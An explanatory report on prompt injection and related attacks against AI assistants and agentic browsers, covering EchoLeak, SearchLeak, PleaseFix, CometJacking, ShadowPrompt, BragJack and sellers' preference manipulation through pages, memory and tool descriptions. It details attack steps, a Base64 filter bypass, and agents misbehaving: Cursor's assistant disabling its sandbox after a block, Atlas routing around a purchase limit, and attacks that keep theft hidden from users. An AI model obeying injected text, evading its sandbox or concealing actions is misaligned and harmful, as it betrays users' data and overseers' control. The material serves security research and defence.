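Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the malicious email. The image in Rehberger's Bing attack did not need a click either. The claim is more defensible if "zero-click" means that the victim did not have to point the assistant at the malicious material. Anyone who could email the victim could try EchoLeak. The attacker could take only what was in the model's context at that moment, such as the chat history and the documents retrieved for the question, and could not browse the whole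 mailbox.

Aim Labs built a working version of the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fully fixed the flaw on its own servers, and Reddy and Gujral date the fix to May. Microsoft published the vulnerability on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

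A year later, researchers used another Microsoft service as a relay. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a security vendor's report, describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained instructions where a search query belonged, and Copilot followed them by searching the victim's email and putting what it found in an image address. A filter was meant to turn the image into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing's image search, an approved destination, which then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical but gives it a score of 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The advisory lists no exploitation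 and states that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

### What does the user see?

A careful SearchLeak victim might have noticed Copilot "thinking" briefly and then giving an odd answer. When the data leaves through a tool, there may be no image or link to notice, and the user may have to rely on the assistant's final reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often that reply reveals the attack.

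The researchers used 949 pairs of a user's request and an injected task from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. In one pair, the user asked for his total spending in March, and the injected task was to transfer money to the attacker. They classed a successful attack as "covert" if the final reply did not reveal the injected task, and as "overt" otherwise. They used GPT-4o to classify the replies. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it labelled 198 as covert, while human reviewers labelled 201.

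Among 2,087 successful attacks of existing kinds, the difference depended largely on what the assistant did last. In 71% of the overt cases it stopped after the injected task, and its reply tended to report that task. In 68% of the covert cases it went back to the user's request first and then answered that. Lee and colleagues therefore designed an attack that directs the assistant to return to the user's request afterward. Without any added defence, it had these results:

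| Model | Attack success rate | Covert successes, as a share of all attempts | Covert successes, as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

An attack can succeed often without being well hidden. ChatInject, which imitates role tags, succeeded on Llama almost exactly as often as the new attack, at 32.1%, but only 2.6% of attempts were covert. In a separate set of 544 data theft tests on the same model, ChatInject succeeded 250 times, and the final reply revealed the attack every time. The new attack succeeded 213 times, 161 of them covertly.

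These models were already old when the study appeared in August 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. A covert attack may leave other signs. Under the new attack, Qwen completed only 35% of users' tasks correctly, down from 90% without an attack, so many users would have received a poor answer, though they might not have suspected theft. The study also assumes that users see only the final reply, but some assistants show each tool call as it happens, so an attentive user could notice the theft there. By the time a final reply mentions a theft, the data has already gone, and the user can still change a stolen password but can't take back a stolen email.

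## What more can go wrong when the assistant works inside the browser?

A browser assistant may reach every site where the user is signed in, while a plugin reaches only the accounts the user has connected to it. The browser assistant also reads strangers' text and can fill in forms, so it often has all three parts of the lethal trifecta from the start.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues hid instructions for Bing Chat in a web page. If a user chatted with Bing while the page was open in a tab, even without asking about it, the chatbot tried to coax personal details out of the user. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's web hosting service, but an attacker could use any other host.

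Bing Chat had to get personal details by talking to the user. Newer assistants can open the user's mailbox and find them there. This weakens the same-origin policy, one of the web's oldest protections, which stops one site from reading a user's data on another.

### The same-origin policy

A browser's same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's pages. It dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. Without it, a malicious page in one tab could read a bank account page open in another. The policy also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

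A page's origin is the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number of its address (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*). The browser compares a script's origin with that of the data and refuses access unless all three parts match. A page on www.example.com loaded over http has the origin (http, www.example.com, 80), while the https version has the origin (https, www.example.com, 443), so a script on one cannot read the other. Dropping the "www" also changes the origin, but moving to another page in the same folder does not.

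The rule restricts scripts but doesn't stop a user from copying an address from an email into a shop's order form. An assistant moves data in much the same way. It reads one page, keeps the contents in its record of the conversation, then opens another page and types them there. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another site's page. But the instruction to move the data may have come from text on the second page, which then works like a script that runs on the assistant.

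Data can also leak between sites without an attacker. If a page embeds material from another site and the user asks the assistant to summarize everything on the screen and put the summary in a text box, the outer site may receive material that its own code could not have read. Wang and colleagues tested five browsers and six models, mostly on artificial web pages, and found leaks both with and without planted instructions.

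The risk depends heavily on the product. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven assistants and found these differences:

| Assistant | Reads a frame from another site? | Reads other sites' tabs? | Reads a masked password? | Types into pages when the user asks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
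| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

On Atlas, they moved data across the boundary from an embedded page to the page around it, and from the surrounding page to the embedded one. The second direction is more worrying because sites with private data often refuse to be embedded, but many pages carry other companies' advertisements, and a malicious advertisement could steal data from the page that displays it.

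In a simplified test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each assistant to do what the page said, without trying to write a convincing injection. Atlas did, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The researchers argue that the first four products in the table rely on the model's resistance to injection to keep sites apart, whereas the same-origin policy does not depend on anyone's judgment. The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and recommended extending the policy to AI agents.

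### Comments, screenshots, links and invitations

Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a complete attack on Comet in August 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks on it. The user only had to click Comet's button for summarizing the page. Comet then took four steps:

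1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address.
2. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could read the reply and take over the Perplexity account. The data left through the site the user was already reading, so blocking unknown servers would not have helped. Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave's report, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. A later test suggested the problem was gone, but after publishing, Brave found it was not and reported it again.

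In a follow-up that October, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice them, but Comet extracted the words when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. A filter that checked only the page's text would have missed them. With Fellou, another AI browser, the instructions could be in plain view, and the user only had to ask the assistant to open the page. Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed its problem.

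CometJacking required only a link to Perplexity, not a malicious page. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes how the link could start a conversation with a question written by the attacker and make Comet consult its memory instead of searching the web. In demonstrations by LayerX, the security vendor Gispan worked for, one click sent the user's emails or calendar entries to the attacker. Comet checked outgoing data for sensitive content, but encoding the data in Base64 was enough to get past the check.

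Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that reaches beyond websites to the user's own computer. The attacker sends a calendar invitation, and when the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, Comet browses folders, opens files and leaks their contents. TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks, and no explicit request* reports a related attack that took passwords from a password manager. Zenity, a security vendor, calls this family of attacks PleaseFix and describes it as zero-click, although the victim still has to ask the assistant for something, as with EchoLeak.

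Comet reached the files through addresses that begin with file://, which browsers use to display documents stored on the computer. Perplexity's first patch, in January 2026, failed when the researchers wrote the file path differently, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. The second, in February, stopped the assistant, but not the user, from opening any file:// address. This block works even if the model follows injected instructions. A similar block can't protect the user's mailbox, which the assistant reaches through a website, because an assistant that couldn't open websites would be of little use.

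SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two more PleaseFix attacks that Zenity published in August 2026. In the first, a user asked ChatGPT Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post directed Atlas to the attacker's page, and from there to WhatsApp, where it sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In another version, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address. Atlas was not allowed to press the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant to place the order.

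The other attack started when a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize recent email. Unlike most of its competitors, Claude can run code inside web pages. It would normally refuse openly malicious code, but invisible instructions in one message got it to load a harmless-looking software package from the attacker's server. The package copied the inbox and could share every file in the user's Google Drive. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having Claude watch Gmail for login codes.

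LayerX tried one method on six products (Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). A malicious page convinced each assistant that it was in a game where the usual rules did not apply. All six then copied login credentials from the victim's GitHub account for the attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (June 2026). The credentials were a harmless test file. The test shows that the method can work on all six products, but not how often it does. LayerX also sells browser security, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

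| Attack | Where the instructions were | What the user did | What the attacker could get | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave on Comet, August 2025 | Reddit comment | Clicked "summarize" | Email address and login code | Repeated fixes, incomplete when Brave last tested |
| Brave on Comet, October 2025 | Faint text in a screenshot | Asked about the screenshot | Use of the browser's tools | Unclear |
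| CometJacking, October 2025 | Link | Clicked it | Emails and calendar entries | Perplexity: "Not Applicable" |
| PleaseFix on Comet, March 2026 | Calendar invitation | Asked Comet to accept the meeting | Local files | Hard block, after a failed first patch |
| LayerX on six products, June 2026 | Web page | Used the assistant on the page | GitHub credentials | OpenAI fixed it; Anthropic's patch failed, says LayerX; Perplexity closed the report; the other three did not reply |
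| PleaseFix on Atlas, August 2026 | Comment on X | Asked for a newsletter signup | WhatsApp contacts, an Amazon order | OpenAI acknowledged it, but had not patched it |
| PleaseFix on Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Email | Asked for a summary of recent email | Inbox, files and accounts | Anthropic classed it as "informative" and had not patched it |

Apart from clicking a strange link, the users did nothing careless. They asked for a summary or accepted a meeting, which is what these products are for, so advice to be careful would have done little to help them. OpenAI shut down Atlas the same month Zenity published its attack, but the Chrome extension that replaced it also works on sites where the user is signed in.

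Perplexity rejected the CometJacking report because it could not identify any security impact. If the demonstrations worked as Gispan describes, the attack stole email, which is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's finding. Anthropic's "informative" label is easier to understand, since Claude was using abilities that Anthropic had deliberately given it. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls such weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury, who is Zenity's chief technology officer, means this as a criticism, but it also explains why a vendor may have no faulty code to correct.

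### Flaws that put words in the user's mouth

In most of these attacks, the model wrongly treated outside text as an instruction. But in CometJacking, Comet's software presented the attacker's text as the user's own question, so the model made no error in answering it. Ordinary software flaws have allowed several similar attacks, which reports often also call prompt injection.

The security vendor Koi found a vulnerability called ShadowPrompt in Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than 3 million users. The extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai, and one subdomain hosted CAPTCHAs made by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and it had a scripting bug that let any website run code inside it. If a user visited a malicious page, the page could load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude a prompt, without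 the user doing anything else. Claude received the prompt as if the user had typed it, and Koi used this to steal access to a Google account.

A "man-in-the-prompt" attack requires a malicious browser extension, or a legitimate one that an attacker has taken over. The box where a user types a question is part of the web page, which extensions can change. Gispan describes how LayerX's test extension submitted its own question to ChatGPT, sent the answer elsewhere and removed the traces. A second demonstration used the Gemini panel in Google Workspace, which can search the user's email and every document that colleagues have shared. LayerX says that 99% of corporate users have at least one extension installed, which indicates how many people could be exposed but not how many extensions are malicious.

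A stronger version, BragJack, appeared in September 2026. Gal Weizman of Forever Security built an extension with the permissions of an ordinary ad blocker and used it to insert code into web pages that browser assistants trust. The attack worked on Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Comet, for example, trusted a Perplexity test site with weaker protection than the main one. The hijacked assistant opened the victim's mailbox and sent a summary to an address Weizman had chosen, according to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). He calls the technique "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from instructions hidden in content. He knew of no real attacks using it.

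In April 2026, LayerX found another flaw of this kind in Claude's extension and named it ClaudeBleed. The extension checked whether a command came from claude.ai, but not which program on that page had sent it, so another extension could send Claude commands. In May, Anthropic restricted outside commands to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

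But another extension that could run code on claude.ai could start any of the nine tasks with a forged click, The Hacker News (2026) reported in July, citing work by Manifold Security. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a program, but Claude's extension did not check the mark. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately. The Hacker News confirmed the flaw in the latest version, which had no patch as of 14 July.

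GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August, with built-in defences against prompt injection. Defences that look for malicious instructions would not catch a forged click, because the click triggers a prompt that Anthropic wrote.

An assistant inside the browser also makes older browser bugs more useful to attackers. Modern browsers run each website in a separate process, so a page that uses a memory bug to take over its own process cannot easily reach other sites. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source AI browsers and seven extensions. In all nine, a hijacked process could send the assistant a forged prompt, and the assistant could then act on other sites. From 2023 to 2025, Chrome had on average at least one bug every two months that would have let an attacker run code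 in such a process.

### Who can fix the problem?

An ordinary software flaw usually has a specific fix, though the fix may be in someone else's software. ShadowPrompt required two fixes. In January 2026, Anthropic changed its extension to accept prompts only from claude.ai itself, and closed the report. It reopened the report two days later because people with older versions of the extension would remain exposed until Arkose Labs fixed the faulty puzzle, which it did in February. Training Claude to recognize injections would not have helped, because Claude had no way to tell the forged prompt from a real one.

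BragJack also led Google to fix Chrome in January 2026 and Microsoft to fix Edge in July, according to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*. The five companies' rewards for the reports ranged from $600 from Anthropic to $7,000 each from Google and Perplexity. Man-in-the-prompt is harder to fix because extensions have legitimate reasons to change pages. The assistant's maker can reject input that a program typed, the browser's maker can limit what extensions may do, and a user or employer can remove extensions they don't need.

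With true prompt injection, the website that carries the text usually can't solve the problem. Reddit was working normally when it displayed a comment, as was Gmail when it delivered an email. According to Zenity, the maker of the password manager 1Password said the root cause of the PleaseFix attack on it was in Perplexity's browser. The model's developer can train it to resist more injections, and the browser's maker can remove a dangerous ability, as Perplexity did with local files. A company that builds an extension on another company's model directly controls only the extension's abilities.

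Some cases involve both kinds of problem, and the companies may then disagree about who is responsible. In October 2026, Weizman reported on the browsers built into five AI coding tools. In Cursor, one of the five, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The assistant read the command and asked for permission to run it, which the user could give by pressing Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the assistant turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the page had told it to. The injection was in the page, but Cursor is responsible for a sandbox that the assistant can turn off. Cursor released a patch three weeks after the report.

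In three other tools, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk after one click. This was an ordinary flaw in file access, so a better model would not have prevented it. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Weizman's reports, saying that users are asked whether they trust a project before they open it. Weizman replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. Anthropic did accept a report that another security company, Noma, filed one day after his. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

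## How do injected instructions make an assistant promote a product?

A seller who wants a better recommendation needs only one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, exposure to text that an outsider can influence, because the assistant itself passes the recommendation on to the user. Stealing a user's emails requires an assistant with all three parts.

The seller's text can be on a page the assistant reads while comparing products, in the assistant's saved memory, or in a plugin's description. Many shoppers could encounter such text. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30–45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

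### Text on a product page

The first thorough tests date from early 2024. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, introduced the term "preference manipulation attack" for text that makes a model favor the attacker's product or plugin over its competitors. They set up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news stories, and put injections on some of them, for example in tiny white letters. Then they asked the AI search engines Bing Copilot and Perplexity to look at the pages and recommend something.

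In one test, Bing had two comparable cameras to choose from. Without an attack, it recommended both every time. With an injection on one camera's page, it recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since the attacker's camera was already recommended every time without the attack, the whole advantage came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

In another test, the invented cameras competed with real ones from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without injections. Injections of a few hidden words raised that to 59.4%, close to the 57.9% rate for the real cameras.

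The attacks worked better when they matched the user's wording. If the user asked for the "best camera" and the injection used the same phrase, the attacker's camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Sellers can't know what each shopper will type, but they can guess common phrases, as search engine optimizers already do.

The main weakness of these tests is that the requests named the researchers' own website, which no real shopper would do. To check whether an injection could work in an ordinary search, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Perplexity read the page in 23 trials across three models and repeated the claim in all 23. The method can therefore work in an open search, but a search for a university laboratory has few competing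 results. A shop would first have to get its page into the results for "camera". The page might not have to rank very high, since Bing read at least one page from below the top ten in half of the searches that Nestaas and colleagues examined.

The injection can also be on a page unrelated to the product. The researchers put one on such a page, with instructions to cite a particular newspaper and ignore all others. Bing followed the instructions at most 25% of the time, most often when the page came last in its results. In 80% of the successful cases, it did not mention the page with the injection, so the newspaper could plausibly have denied any involvement.

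Attackers can also put injections in customer reviews. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a reviewer could use even an assistant that only summarizes reviews to promote one product or discredit another. In a test for *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), researchers added an injection to a review to stop a shopping agent from buying the product. A competitor could do the same to an honest seller's product.

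### The sellers' dilemma

If injections work, competitors have a reason to copy them. Nestaas and colleagues argue that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking no matter what the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had attacked.

The table shows the payoffs for two sellers, using numbers invented to illustrate the argument. Each cell gives how many answers out of 100 recommend the first seller, then how many recommend the second.

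| | Second seller stays honest | Second seller attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller stays honest** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **First seller attacks** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

If the second seller stays honest, the first can raise its number from 60 to 80 by attacking. If the second seller attacks, the first can raise its number from 20 to 40 by attacking too. The same is true for the second seller, so both attack and get 40 each instead of 60. This happens whenever a seller does best by attacking alone, second best when both are honest, third best when both attack, and worst when it is the only honest one (here 80 > 60 > 40 > 20).

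Both sellers can lose because an assistant may recommend several products or none. If it always recommended exactly one, two equal attacks would leave the sellers neither better nor worse off than before.

The experiments used four competing products and varied how many of their sellers attacked. An honest seller always gained by starting to attack, but every product's recommendation rate fell as more sellers did so. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

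The dilemma doesn't arise with every model. In a version with news plugins, Claude 3 Opus preferred a neutral plugin that collected news from many sources. One attacking plugin could overcome this preference, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. This behavior gives sellers a reason not to attack. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, and attacking was always advantageous.

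### Tests of shopping agents

Later tests used agents that choose or buy products for the user. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, AI agents ordered meals from restaurants and hired contractors. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others used invented awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or one of two prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often redirected every payment to the attacker.

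The results suggest that blunt attacks work less well on newer models. But the researchers also found a bias toward the first offer. When several businesses made offers, the agents accepted the first one 60–100% of the time. A business would therefore have gained far more by answering quickly, which involves no deception, than by inventing an award.

Subtler manipulation can raise the price a user pays. In *AgentLAB* (2026), researchers placed persuasive text in several search results and product pages. In one run, the agent saw a price of $13.71 but chose an item for $49.99 after reading, for example, that premium products last three times longer. The planted text generally moved agents toward items that cost two to three times as much, although the user's request had not changed.

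An attack may use an altered image instead of words, leaving no suspicious text for a filter to find. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a picture of a watch made of candy so that an AI model would represent it internally much as it represents an Apple Watch. OpenAI's Atlas browser recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors.

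Other attacks change the quantity ordered instead of the brand. In a public hacking competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a user wanted a single pack of coffee. A fake developer note on the product page claimed the options were mislabeled and instructed the agent to choose the three-pack without telling the user. In at least one attempt, the agent ignored the note and followed the user's request.

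### An instruction in the assistant's memory

Memory poisoning can let a seller influence later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already trying this for promotion, and named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

A website can include a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favor the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

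Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind (the report's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) gives the correct number of companies, but some press reports wrongly said there were more than 50. The companies were real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Most of the published examples asked the assistant to treat a website as an authority or cite it in future. The most aggressive ones put whole advertisements, including product features, into the assistant's memory.

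Ready-made tools make this easy. Microsoft traced the practice to software such as CiteMET, a free package that adds the buttons to a website. The Hacker News names a second tool, AI Share Button URL Creator, which generates the links. Sellers advertise such tools as a "growth hack" for AI search, so some of the 31 companies may have considered the buttons ordinary marketing.

The study counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation or purchase changed as a result. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned memory is invented. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviors in Copilot.

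The most direct evidence of an effect is a demonstration with a made-up productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots in which an assistant's saved memories list the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. This shows that an assistant can save the instruction, but not that its later advice changed. Testing that would require asking the same questions many times with and without the saved memory, because the answers vary anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* cites a report by the research company SparkToro that AI brand recommendations differ across nearly every query.

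The count of 31 companies is probably too low, since the researchers looked for the links in email and the buttons are mostly on websites. Every prompt Microsoft found contained a phrase such as "remember" or "trusted source", and the search query it published for its customers looks for such words. If its researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed prompts with other wording.

As in CometJacking, the attacker's text reaches the assistant as the user's own request, so these links deceive the user more than the model. A visitor can see the text by holding the pointer over the button, and it appears in the assistant's input box after the click, but someone who wants a quick summary is unlikely to read it.

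An attacker can also try to poison an assistant's memory with hidden text on a page. This is a true indirect injection and needs no special link. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the security vendor Forcepoint described this method in August 2026. According to Forcepoint, an agent saves the hidden text as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

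### A plugin description that wins the choice

When several plugins can do the same job, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions. A plugin maker that charges for each use, or earns money from advertising, profits whenever the model chooses its plugin.

Nestaas and colleagues showed in 2024 that a manipulated description could make a model choose a news plugin up to 7.2 times as often as a comparable competitor. Accusing the makers of all other plugins of serious crimes worked, but calling the plugin the best news source on the internet was not enough.

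Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, applied the attack to MCP servers. They tested five models on eight kinds of server, such as those for checking the weather or searching the web, and asked ten questions for each kind. Each model chose between the manipulated server and five others that did the same job, so a random choice would have picked the manipulated one 16.67% of the time.

A crude version of the attack added a sentence to the tool's description calling it the best in the world. The models then chose the tool 100% of the time in almost every setting. Adding the word "best" to the tool's name also worked in most cases, but sometimes did worse than chance with GPT-4o.

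Because users and reviewers would notice such boasts, the researchers also tried four styles of advertising: fake expert endorsement, emotional appeal, exaggeration and subliminal suggestion. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and a genetic algorithm made them less conspicuous. In each round, the algorithm altered and combined descriptions, and GPT-4o kept those that looked least suspicious. The attack success rates for these descriptions differed widely between models:

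| Model | Average | Least effective style | Most effective style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 84% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 64% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 39% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 29% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 14% | 35% |

Fake expert endorsement was the most effective style for every model except GPT-4o. It was also one of the hardest to detect. Five models each judged whether eight descriptions of each type looked suspicious. Of the 40 judgments for each type, 15 flagged the crude boasts (37.5%), four flagged the honest originals (10%) and none flagged the fake endorsements.

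The averages are better evidence than the individual results. Wang and colleagues calculated the 16.67% baseline but did not measure it, and models often make the same choice every time they see the same list. GPT-4o, for example, chose the manipulated search tool every time with one advertising style and never with the other three. A single score of 100% may therefore partly reflect which tool the model preferred. GPT-4o's average of 22% is close to chance, but the other four averages are much too high to be explained this way.

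The researchers also tested what happens when most sellers cheat. They gave each model eight servers for telling the time, only two of which had honest descriptions. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose an honest one every time and said they preferred the most straightforward tool, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 always chose a manipulated one. This resembles Claude's earlier return to the neutral news plugin. The test covered only one kind of server, but it suggests that exaggerated claims stop working on some models when too many servers make them.

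In these tests the competing tools did the same job, so the user lost little if the model chose the wrong one. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that differed in which questions they could answer. The study took 20 real data tools from an online store, half for Amazon and half for Instagram, and checked which of them could answer each of 360 questions per platform. An AI seller agent wrote each tool's description. It was told to get the tool chosen more often, and its instructions mentioned neither exaggeration nor honesty. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions. Over 19 rounds, the seller agents could see which tools the buyers chose and rewrite their descriptions.

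With all five seller models, the descriptions promised more and more data, including data that the tools usually failed to deliver. The researchers call this "toolflation". With four of the models it stayed mild, and the buyers' success rate ended at most seven percentage points below where it began. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half of the claims in a description contradicted the sample of the tool's output that the seller had seen. The sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly the same, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list. On the Amazon questions, the buyers' success rate fell from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% that random choice would have achieved. The best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

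Most of the team works at Google or Google DeepMind, so they had no commercial reason to single out a Google model. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the selling models to claim only what their tools return, made Gemini's exaggeration mild. But the seller writes those instructions, and a seller who profits from exaggeration may leave the sentence out.

### Where does unfair promotion begin?

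The seller agents in that market made false claims, as advertisers did long before AI, but none of them issued a command. It is not obvious that false claims belong in the same category as prompt injection. The headphone shop in the earlier example can influence an assistant in at least four ways. It can hide a command in white text, state on the page that audio experts recommend the headphones, rewrite the page to answer the questions shoppers ask, or pay for a placement labeled "Sponsored".

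The hidden command is the clearest case. It gives the assistant no reason to prefer the headphones and is meant to replace the shopper's criteria with the shop's. The headphones may be the best, but telling the assistant what to conclude is still an attack, and it would be one even in plain black text at the bottom of the page. Hiding the command also suggests that the shop expects shoppers to object, although invisible text is not always dishonest. For instance, search engines encourage websites to add image descriptions that most visitors never see, but these only tell a machine what is in the picture.

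**Visible persuasive copy** is harder to judge. Shops are free to tell human customers that experts recommend a product, and if the claim is true, an assistant should take it into account. The argument for treating such copy as an attack is that the claim may be false and assistants may give it too much weight.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how strongly a sales sentence sways a model. They showed models two closely matched products, added one sales sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The tests covered 113,472 choices and seven models, mostly older ones. A large premium can be reasonable, since "chosen by over 10,000 customers" is useful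 information if true. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" also earned one of the largest premiums over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both mean the same thing.

Nestaas and colleagues doubted that anyone could draw a clear line here, because it might require deciding whether each persuasive claim is true. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, avoid this problem by testing whether the seller has "standing" to make the claim. A seller may describe its own product but not a competitor's. In their main example, a coding agent has to choose between two software packages. The description of one falsely presents it as the successor to the other and says that the other is no longer in development. The agent installs the supposed successor, although the other package has 69 times as many weekly downloads and was updated much more recently.

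Such sentences changed the agent's choice in all 72 main test cases, and in about half of the decisions by 13 other agents. Telling the agent who wrote each description did not help, because it repeated the attribution but still treated the claim as true. The proposed check flagged only 0.9% of ordinary pairs of descriptions, so most honest sellers would not notice it.

The standing test ignores whether a claim is true, which causes two problems. It would also flag an honest warning that a competitor's product is unsafe or abandoned, and it allows any lie that sellers tell about their own products, including the fake endorsements in MPMA and the inflated descriptions in Toolflation. Louck and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. The test is still useful for identifying sabotage. False praise is better classed as deception than as prompt injection, since the assistant is using the text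 as information, as it should, and the information is wrong.

**Ordinary optimization** is the hardest method to call an attack. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers without inventing features. The products gained an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised its product's share by 23.6 points.

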